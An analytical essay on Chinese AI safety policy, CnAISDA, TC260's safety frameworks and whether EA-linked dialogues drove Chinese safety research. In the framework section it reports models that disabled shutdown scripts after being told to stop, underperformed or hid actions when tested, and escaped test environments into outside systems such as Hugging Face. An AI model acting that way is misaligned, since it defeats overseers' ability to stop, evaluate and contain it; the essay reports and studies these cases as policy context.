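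A month later, party leaders backed the idea at the Third Plenum, a meeting where they set out economic and social plans for the next five years. They adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". They didn't specify which risks they meant, and *anquan* covers nearly all of them. They listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests they had disasters in mind, but the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu Province then wrote an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology". His article shows that frontier safety was an acceptable reading of the decision, but it doesn't show that the leaders intended that reading.

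Several groups were now competing to become the national institute. Beijing and Shanghai each had a new municipal body, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In September 2024 Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA took five months later, so Zeng either knew about the plans for CnAISDA or helped make them.

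Foreign governments weren't sure whom to call. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, searched for government-linked bodies that already did the work of the British and American institutes, and recommended five:

- CAICT, for testing models
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, for research and testing
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, for standards
- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, for international cooperation
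- BAAI, also for international cooperation

Elmgren and Guest also cite a March 2024 announcement in which Concordia and CAICT, a ministry's think tank, jointly asked for examples of good practice in frontier AI safety. Nine months later, CAICT helped organize the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies endorsed. This earlier collaboration is stronger evidence of influence on policy than a seat on a committee, although CAICT could have collected the examples without Concordia's help.

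### What CnAISDA does

CnAISDA first appeared in public in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The government had let the candidate institutions share the role instead of choosing one. Members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development, an industrial body under the same ministry as CAICT, is a more surprising member because it had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

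The association mainly represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, and it also advises the government. It doesn't test models, though some of its members do, and it can't give developers orders. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff, while in mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English, which is poorly suited to influencing Chinese developers. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

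CnAISDA took up catastrophic risk when newer institutes were dropping the subject. France and India had announced their institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. The document CnAISDA presented in Paris called for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. These ideas are very close to the Venice statement from five months earlier. The document's Chinese version is slightly weaker because it calls for warnings about such systems but omits the thresholds.

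The document also called for the ability to curb the spread of dangerous models. Fu Ying, who announced the association in Paris, viewed open models more favorably in an article about the launch. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse, but disagreed with Bengio, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find. This disagreement matters more than most of what the document covers because China has many of the leading open-model developers.

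Four of the people who built CnAISDA, Fu, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng, had each signed at least two IDAIS statements before the launch, and Yao and Zeng had signed three. The institutes that Yao and Xue lead hosted the Paris event. Yao also warned bluntly at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". There may be no closer match between the people EA-linked organizations reached and the people who went on to build something. But the dialogues can't have introduced all four to the problem. Xue, for example, had chaired the advisory body that issued the 2021 Ethical Norms, which demanded human control.

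Fu had said the association had government support, but no official confirmed this publicly until July 2025. Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at China's main economic planning agency, did so at CnAISDA's session at that year's World AI Conference. Concordia AI reports that the association also released updated company commitments there, and that five more companies had joined the original 17. The signatories promised to do more to assess how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios" and to take part in international safety discussions. The new text doesn't define the frontier risks it mentions. CAICT also published summaries of 43 safety practices, but they were too general to show what any particular company does.

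### Imported ideas or a seat at the table

Singer and colleagues give two explanations for these developments and see some truth in both. One is that a few "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their reputation and contacts to get a policy adopted, brought ideas about catastrophic risk into China from abroad and adapted them to Chinese politics. EA-linked organizations would then deserve some of the credit, because the dialogues and the extinction statement were among the ways these people came into contact with foreign colleagues. The other explanation is that the Chinese government wanted to take part in international discussions of AI and needed someone to represent it. In that case, its support for CnAISDA would be little evidence of how much the leadership feared the technology.

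The second explanation better fits how CnAISDA is set up. A government mainly worried about dangerous Chinese models would have given its institute testers and some authority over developers. But a country could take part in international discussions without raising existential risk, as France and India had done with their institutes. The scientists seem to have introduced that subject, while the state chose to give the institute little power.

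Singer and colleagues proposed treating the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence within China, based on how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was middling. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang's published remarks on safety had changed little from the year before. The conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan that proposed shared safety testing and emergency response, but no government body was responsible for carrying it out.

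New people had begun to talk about loss of control. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the officials. He hadn't spoken publicly about frontier safety before, but at the July conference he warned that AI might go beyond human prediction and control once it ran its own training. He signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, so he had apparently come to this worry without the dialogues.

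Another possible route did run through them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, came to Shanghai that month for the dialogue and the conference, apparently his first visit to China. He, Yao and Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member. The official account doesn't specify which risks they discussed, but Hinton was talking about loss of control almost everywhere else he went.

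### Three versions of a safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the easiest way to follow official thinking, because TC260 has published three versions of it in two years. TC260 works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

The first version, from September 2024, described loss of control as a future possibility. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In March 2024, scientists at the Beijing dialogue had included self-copying and power-seeking among their red lines. Such lists were common by September, so TC260 may have found these ideas elsewhere.

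In the second version, a year later, TC260 added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports. By this time it was treating parts of the scenario as current events. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI is already starting to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that this may outrun people's ability to predict and control it. A box on unexpected behavior describes models that had:

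- changed or disabled a shutdown script and carried on working after a user told them to stop
- performed worse on purpose, or hidden what they had done, once they noticed they were in a test
- broken out of a test environment and into real outside systems

TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports without naming anyone. The first closely resembles experiments that Palisade Research published in 2025. The third resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Chinese standards officials were evidently following Western safety research and incident reports closely, which did not require anyone to visit Beijing.

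Loss of control is still a small part of a long document. TC260 calls innovation the first priority, and its list of AI safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. Few AI safety researchers in Berkeley would count that as a safety risk, but it fits the Chinese term *anquan*, which means both safety and security. TC260 is more candid about open models than many Chinese developers are. It acknowledges weaknesses in open models' safeguards, but also complains that outsiders can't inspect the safeguards of closed models.

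The larger weakness is that these are guidelines, and Elmgren and Guest describe the first version as voluntary. They also noticed a change in another TC260 text, a standard for testing generative AI. An early draft mentioned long-term risks, including AI deception and the production of biological weapons. TC260 later started turning it into a more authoritative national standard, closer to being binding, and the first draft of that version didn't mention those risks. This is only one example, but it suggests that officials accept such language more readily in documents that companies are free to ignore.

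The regulator came closer to imposing duties in May 2026, when it and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior, and users should have the final say over the agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. In practice this will more often involve an agent deleting the wrong files than scheming against its owner, but the same controls would help with both.

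### Xi's speech and the quarrel over slowing down

When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, he called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control". Both phrases appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that compiles the most encouraging lines to show that China is willing to cooperate.

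Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. The Politburo had listed all of these except laws in April 2025, and two months after Xi's speech TC260 used the same list as Xi in its principle on preventing loss of control. A few scientists may have brought the worry to the leadership's attention, but it was now standard official language that any ministry could repeat without consulting them.

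It was also useful for criticizing the United States. A week after Xi's speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong explained the danger with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that uses up the whole planet to meet its only goal, making paper clips. He also quoted Hinton, who had attended the dialogues and had estimated in Shanghai the year before that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI escaping control completely. Zhong blamed the incident on America's market-led approach. This argument became harder to sustain in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

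In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic.

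The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI that same week in the magazine *China Cyberspace*. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* reports that Chen called for a "comprehensive security barrier". His concerns were rather different from Amodei's. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he put threats to social stability (deepfakes and influence operations) first and cyberattacks second. He didn't mention human extinction, but he warned that American models, including one of Anthropic's, could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

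TC260 released its third framework, which includes the passage about models that resist shutdown, one day after Chen's essay. The two are compatible, because the foreign ministry was objecting to a particular proposal. Amodei wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and still supported export controls on advanced chips, so China would be agreeing to slow down while staying behind. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) likewise reports that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei also couldn't speak for Washington, as President Trump had called fears of extinction a "hoax" that same week.

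Beijing has warned about AI risks, but it calls for monitoring, emergency plans and human control while development continues. It does not call for a slowdown in any of the documents mentioned here. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Someone who believes that can take loss of control seriously and still think a pause is unnecessary. Many American executives held much the same view until recently.

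Gabriel Wagner told reporters that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The News International gives Wagner's affiliation as "Concordia University", probably a mistake for Concordia AI. Amodei and the Chinese government do describe similar risks, but they agree much less about the remedy. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that neither government seems ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

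### The warning in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 *Qiushi* published the bluntest warning yet, this time in the journal itself. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), which appeared on the journal's website on 16 November, states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival.

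All of this is in one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on faked recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Elsewhere Qing complains at greater length about unequal access to AI, foreign export controls and exclusive clubs of rich countries. But the party uses *Qiushi* to tell its members what to think about, so the editors are unlikely to have included a remark about human survival by accident. Eleven days later they published the passage again in a shorter article on the journal's website.

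Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) relays his judgment but cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The essay doesn't call for slowing down.

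Its recommendations are also much milder than its warning. A companion article on the journal's website repeats that governments should set red lines and keep AI under human control, but it proposes that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it would postpone cooperation on models that escape human control.

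Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary said they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's short published account added little detail. Keeping people involved in military decisions is much easier to agree on than limits for the most capable models, since it requires neither country to give up anything it is trying to build.

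## Did the contacts cause the growth?

Chinese universities, companies and officials pay more attention to severe AI risks than they did in 2022. EA-linked organizations met many of them during that time, but ChatGPT also came out, models became far more capable and the government began asking for safety work. The contacts probably explain only a small part of the growth in research. They may explain more of what a handful of senior scientists put into policy documents, though that is harder to show.

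The EA explanation predicts that safety work grew more at reached institutions than at unreached ones, so the test compares one change with another:

D = (R₁ − R₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

R₀ and R₁ are the average output of the reached institutions before and after, and U₀ and U₁ are the same averages for the unreached ones. D is the growth at reached institutions minus the growth at unreached institutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reached institutions went from 2 papers a year to 10 while unreached institutions went from 1 to 7. D would be 8 − 6 = 2, so the estimated effect of contact would be two extra papers a year, not eight. This estimate is correct only if the reached institutions would have added six papers a year without contact, as the unreached ones did.

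### Eight institutions, graded

Nobody appears to have published counts of safety papers by institution for the years on both sides of first contact. The dataset behind *The State of AI Safety in China* starts in April 2023, a month before two Tsinghua professors signed the extinction statement. It ends in May 2024, before anyone at Shanghai AI Laboratory or Fudan had a known contact. The table therefore uses rough grades:

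- 0: no known safety work
- 1: ethical principles, or safety research in the broad sense
- 2: at least one study or tool aimed at severe risks from the newest models
- 3: more than a year of such work, or an institute devoted to it

| Institution | First known contact | Strength of contact | End of 2022 | At first contact | Latest | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | May 2023 | Strong (convened dialogues) | 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
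| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Around 2019 | Strong (hosted events) | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Zeng Yi's groups | 2020 | Medium (joint paper, signatures) | 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Peking University (Yang Yaodong's group) | October 2023 | Strong (joint survey) | 0 | 1 | 3 | +3 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | September 2024 | Strong (joint framework) | 0 | 2 | 3 | +3 |
| Fudan University | July 2025 | Weak (signatures) | 1 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
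| Tianjin University | None known | None | 0 | – | 2 | +2 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | None known | None | 0 | – | 2 | +2 |

The six reached institutions rose by 2.0 grades on average, as did the two unreached ones, so D is zero. That figure is unreliable. A step from 0 to 1 isn't the same size as a step from 2 to 3, so even averaging the grades is questionable. Tianjin and Fudan each published more than one study of severe risks, and a generous grader could give both a 3, which would make D about −0.3. A strict grader might decide that Shanghai Jiao Tong's benchmark for AI agents isn't about severe risks and give the university a 1, which would make D +0.5. The scale also stops at 3, so Tsinghua couldn't have risen by more than two grades however much the dialogues helped it.

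The order of events is a little more informative than the averages. Among institutions with known contact, about a third of the growth since 2022 (4 grades out of 12) came before the first known contact. That includes all of Fudan's growth and most of Shanghai AI Laboratory's. The four institutions with strong contact rose by 2.25 grades on average, against 1.5 for the two with weaker contact, which favors the EA explanation. But the two with no known contact rose by more than those with weaker contact.

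EA-linked organizations reached two of the eight leading developers, Zhipu and ByteDance. Two of the eight, Zhipu and Moonshot, have delayed or weakened a model because of a severe risk. That is one of the two reached companies and one of the six others, which favors the EA explanation. But two companies picked at random from the eight would include at least one of the reached companies 46% of the time (1 − 15/28). One more weakened model, or one undisclosed contact, could change the comparison considerably.

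### Selection, leaks and bad timing

Organizers look for people who are already interested, and such people would probably have done more safety work than their colleagues anyway, so D is too high. Yang Yaodong is an example. According to the Berggruen Institute's profile, *Yaodong Yang*, he has published more than 100 papers, is BAAI's chief scientist for the safety of large language models, and took a leading role in alignment for several Chinese models. Anyone looking for a Chinese alignment researcher to invite would have found him quickly. He signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, made him a fellow for 2024–2025. We can't tell from his career since then what the invitations did for him, because the qualities that got him invited would also have helped him without them.

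Ideas also spread from reached institutions to unreached ones, which makes D too low. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has no known direct contact, but in July 2024 its website carried a report on AI safety as a "global public good". Singer and colleagues note that the lead drafter was Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who had signed the Beijing statement four months earlier. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote the report, so it was working with a dialogue participant two months before its own researchers signed any statement. Concordia counted ByteDance's responsible-AI team among China's key safety groups in 2024, but the researchers who did the work were in the United States, where they could meet Western safety researchers without an organized dialogue.

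Influence that spreads through papers is a bigger problem for the test, because any institution can read them. Tianjin's tests for power-seeking closely follow categories that Anthropic had published. If every Chinese group learned about AI risk from the same Western papers, reached and unreached groups would grow equally. D would then be zero even if EA donors had paid for all of the papers, because it measures only the effect of direct contact.

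Timing is the hardest problem in judging whether the contacts caused the growth. There was little EA-linked contact before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* describes the movement's Chinese forums in those years as made up mostly of expatriates and people outside China, who wrote mainly in English and repeated Western ideas. Almost all the contacts that matter happened in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, when interest was growing everywhere.

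Only BAAI and Zeng's groups had known contact before ChatGPT, so they offer the best available evidence of what contact did without ChatGPT. By the end of 2022, after two or three years of contact, each had produced principles and essays but little technical research on severe risks. Both took up that research afterwards. This suggests that contact alone achieved little, though the contact consisted of one man's work with BAAI and one joint paper on ethics.

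### What else could explain the growth

If ChatGPT caused the growth, Chinese institutions should have started safety work at about the same time, whether or not anyone had contacted them, whereas if contact caused it, each should have started after its own first meeting. Four institutions in the table published their first known safety work within about six months of each other: Peking University in July 2023, Tianjin in September, Shanghai AI Laboratory in November and Shanghai Jiao Tong in January 2024. Their first contacts came in October 2023 or later, and at least one never had any. This timing fits the ChatGPT explanation much better than the EA one.

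In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) also treats ChatGPT as the turning point. He dates the first public concern among elite Chinese scientists to around 2020 and says that technical and policy discussion increased quickly in the first half of 2023. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, for example, had mentioned safety in talks since about 2020 but did so more often and more urgently in 2023.

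ChatGPT's release explains the start of the growth better than the rise since mid-2025, when chatbots were already familiar. More capable models and a series of incidents are a likelier cause of the later rise. If they are the cause, research topics should follow recent incidents. After Chinese cybersecurity authorities warned about the OpenClaw agent in early 2026, TC260 made agent safety one of its six priorities for AI safety standards that year, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. No dialogue had made agents its main subject. The dialogue organizers were also responding to events, since the London dialogue in April turned to cyberattacks just after models had become good at them.

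The incidents may also have given Zhipu a commercial reason to act. Graylin and colleagues report that when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July, defenders turned to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because an American model had refused to help them. A few weeks later, Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 as a model for cyber defense in a staged release.

If state demand caused the growth, safety work should follow official priorities and appear at every institution that answers to the government. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, whether or not they had contact with EA-linked organizations. There should also be little work on loss of control, which the government think tank CAICT ranked as a medium-to-low priority in 2025 because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI. The large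 share of Chinese papers on jailbreaks and robustness fits this explanation well, but Tianjin's work on power-seeking and Fudan's on self-copying don't, because no regulator is known to have asked for either.

State funding was too small and came too late to have started the growth. According to the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, the National Natural Science Foundation's first call for projects on value alignment was worth 3 million yuan, and two of its six topics concerned safety. Another call, worth 20 million yuan, had 11 topics, one of which covered fairness and attacks on models. If the foundation split the money evenly among topics, safety got about 2.8 million yuan, or roughly $390,000, from the two calls. By then, Chinese researchers had been publishing safety papers every month for about a year.

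Official interest in safety may also fade. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the country sees its technological position and how its economy is doing. On that view, the government could lose interest in safety again even if Concordia and the dialogues carried on as before, which the EA explanation gives no reason to expect.

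State demand and EA-linked contact are hard to separate at the top because they involve some of the same people. Concordia AI lists five leaders of a new standards group that first met on 31 March 2026. The chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, had attended the Shanghai dialogue eight months earlier, and one of the four vice-chairs, CAICT's Wei Kai, had signed the dialogue's statement. At the meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The state created the group and also put officials from the police and cybersecurity agencies among its leaders. Even so, the group may be discussing frontier risks partly because of who attended the Shanghai dialogue.

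Foreign customers would give companies a motive for safety work that universities lack. Graylin and colleagues found that by July 2026 Chinese developers earned little from text and general assistants at home, and foreign demand was driving their growth. If foreign customers cause safety work, the companies that sell most abroad should do most of it and favor tests that foreigners recognize. In April 2024 Chinese companies including Baidu, Tencent and Ant Group helped OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others write two international standards for testing AI security. Ant's employees wrote most of one, and the other includes five tests for "excessive agency", meaning an AI system that does more than anyone intended. This fits the customer explanation, but the standards are mostly about security. Foreign buyers mainly choose Chinese models because they are cheap and open, and there is little sign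 that they ask about loss of control.

Academic fashion is a plausible rival explanation. If it drove the growth, researchers would arrive quickly when a subject became easy to publish on, stay with the parts that gave clean results, and leave when something newer came along. There is some evidence of this turnover. When Concordia tightened its criteria for key safety groups in 2024, it dropped five of its original 13 groups for having too few relevant papers and added four new ones. The EA explanation predicts more persistence, especially on unfashionable subjects. The fashion and ChatGPT explanations predict growth at nearly the same dates, and it may not be worth separating them, since ChatGPT made the subject fashionable.

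The contacts could still have played a supporting role. ChatGPT could have made Chinese scientists curious about the risks, and a forum or a dialogue could have given the curious ones something to do next. The contacts would then have affected only people who were already interested, and comparing averages across eight institutions would probably miss that effect.

### What researchers and students say

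Asking Chinese researchers what turned them toward safety would make most of these inferences unnecessary, but hardly anyone seems to have done so in public. In MIRI's collection of Chinese statements, scientists say what they fear much more often than how they came to fear it. Zeng Yi, for instance, told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in both the short and long term, and that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. He also signed the 2023 call for a pause in giant AI experiments, but neither the speech nor the signature explains how he became worried.

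Sheehan never mentions effective altruism, and he explains the change through ChatGPT, worried scientists and a government that listens to them. Yet several of the events he cites as evidence of the change, including the June 2023 forum at BAAI and the first two dialogues, had EA-linked organizers. If such meetings were a cause of the change, his account leaves out the organizers' role. But they may have been a symptom of it, since Yao was giving talks about safety three years before the first dialogue. Sheehan also says that much of the Chinese technical research built on work from Western universities, which supports the idea that papers mattered more than meetings.

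Sheehan makes one point that supports the EA explanation on policy. He argues that executives dominate American debates about AI, whereas in China academics fill the advisory bodies and the government consults them on policy. Reaching four or five of the right professors could therefore matter more in Beijing than in Washington. It would matter less inside companies, and Sheehan found that leading Chinese companies published relatively little safety work.

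What people told Graylin two years later is consistent with this. Developers mostly treated safety as a matter of compliance. Loss of control was rarely one of their priorities, but it was getting more attention at some safety institutions. EA-linked organizations have had the most contact with safety institutions and the least with developers, so we would expect this pattern if their contacts caused the growth. But we would also expect it without those contacts, because safety is these institutions' job.

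Surveys of Chinese students help show whether the concern spread beyond the professors. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, just after the Beijing dialogue. They recruited students through forums open only to current students and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan each. About 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, and 64% disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. About 80% thought AI would do more good than harm.

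Those two universities had more EA-linked contact than almost any others in China, yet AI risk was clearly not a common worry among their students. The results don't rule out an effect from the contact, since there is no comparison with students elsewhere, such as in Tianjin. The students did show some concern about AI. When asked which risk from AI worried them most, they chose existential risk second most often, after surveillance and loss of privacy. A worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems was supported by 35% and opposed by 43%. American adults also ranked AI last among causes of extinction in an earlier poll, so the low ranking isn't peculiar to China.

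The 17% can't be meaningfully compared with the 68% in Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey who said that strong AI would pose an existential risk. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't show that concern collapsed. One advantage of the students' survey is that Corvino and his co-author had little reason to want a low number, since they were themselves part of the contact between EA-linked organizations and Beijing's universities. Corvino had earlier done research on AI governance under the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Nick Corvino*, and his co-author had been an intern at Concordia and CAICT, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Boshen Li*.

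A survey could ask the several hundred Chinese researchers who have written safety papers what first interested them in the subject, and when. It would be inexpensive and would provide more evidence than all of these sources combined. The answer options should include having been told to work on the subject by a supervisor.

### Dialogues with no link to effective altruism

Perhaps any regular contact with foreign experts would have had the same result. Concordia counted eight dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to early 2024. Only two were mainly about frontier safety, so the other six can serve as a rough control group. Most participants across all eight dialogues came from foreign policy and the military, and few were scientists or worked in industry.

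The best-known dialogue on other subjects is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank with no known tie to effective altruism, and Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua. It deals with AI and national security, especially military uses of AI. Singer and colleagues describe the center's talks with American think tanks as long-standing, so Fu was discussing AI's dangers with Americans well before she signed her first dialogue statement in March 2024. If foreign contact influenced her, the Brookings dialogue may deserve as much credit as the EA-funded one. However, she signed warnings about existential risk only at the scientists' dialogues, which suggests that the two covered different subjects.

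Governments have so far agreed more on military uses of AI than on the scientists' red lines on self-copying or deception, which have led to no comparable agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and two years later the American account of the Shenzhen talks again included human involvement in military decisions. This may only mean that both militaries would have kept people in charge of nuclear weapons anyway, but it at least shows that EA-linked organizers were not the only people raising human control with Chinese officials.

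Three Chinese figures with no known link to an EA-linked organization have also voiced concern about AI. A scholar of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai argued in 2025 that China should treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. An engineer on a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, wrote that loss of control could threaten humanity's existence. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, telling a defense conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI.

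An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, Fu's center, is less hopeful about meetings of any kind. The writer watched Hinton give his usual warning to scientists and officials who "nodded gravely". The writer complains that experts at one conference after another agree on the risks and sign declarations, and then everyone goes back to competing as soon as the panels end.

### What it took to credit Pugwash

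The usual precedent for the dialogues is the Cold War's Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Gardels credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, among others, but doesn't explain how anyone knows. Historians have found it difficult to establish. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, a study for Open Philanthropy, lists the privacy of the conferences and the organization's complicated structure among the obstacles. (The main funder of the dialogues had evidently thought about their predecessor.)

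Timing is also a problem in the Pugwash case. Soviet and Western scientists could hardly communicate under Stalin, and preparations for a conference began soon after he died in March 1953, according to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*. The thaw after his death could have led to both the meetings and the later treaties, much as the release of ChatGPT could have led to both the dialogues and the Chinese research.

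Kraft (2018) uses Jan Voorhees's distinction between direct influence on a government's policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which it makes that policy. Kraft concludes that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. The evidence includes messages of support that heads of state sent to the conferences in the 1960s and later tributes from senior politicians on both sides, including Kissinger. Such tributes are better evidence than the participants' own opinion of their work, but politicians can praise scientists without having been persuaded by them.

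The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses is the more persuasive case, because the Soviet government changed its position. In the mid-1960s American scientists told their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and related meetings that missile defenses would speed up the arms race, since each side would build more missiles to get through them. Most Soviet officials thought this was absurd. As late as 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin defended missile defenses to the American president as a way of saving lives. His government signed the treaty five years later, and in the meantime some of the Soviet scientists who had heard the argument had access to the leadership. But people who have studied the episode disagree about how much the scientists contributed, because the Soviet Union also had reason to fear that America would build the better system.

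The Chinese case lacks most of this. The dialogues are not known to have reversed any official position. The Ethical Norms of 2021 called for human control two years before the first dialogue. Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross, two months before the scientists in Beijing specified what those lines should be. He may have got the phrase from their Oxford statement, but Chinese officials were already using "red line" for many limits, such as the minimum area of farmland.

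The known AI briefings to China's leaders also suggest that the dialogues did not cause the growth. Two scientists are known to have briefed the Politburo on AI, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025, and neither signed any of the first four statements. In 2024 Gao still described AGI as a distant possibility.

The idea that comes closest to being traceable is "early warning thresholds", which CnAISDA took up in Paris after the scientists in Venice had asked for them. The idea is specific, and some of the same people were involved in both places. But only the English text mentioned thresholds, and the document was not binding, so the influence was more on what the association told foreigners than on what the government did in China.

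Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* argues that scientists in the Cold War West had little political power compared with mass movements, and that the two sides' politics differed in this respect. If Sheehan is right about Chinese academics, a small dialogue has a better chance of influencing Chinese policy than its size suggests. Showing such influence would require evidence similar to the record of the missile treaty, in which an official held one view, somebody argued for another at a meeting, and the official or his papers later attributed a decision to that argument. The only testimony of this kind so far is Zhang Ya-Qin's remark that governments had used the statements, which would be much more useful if he named a policy that drew on them.
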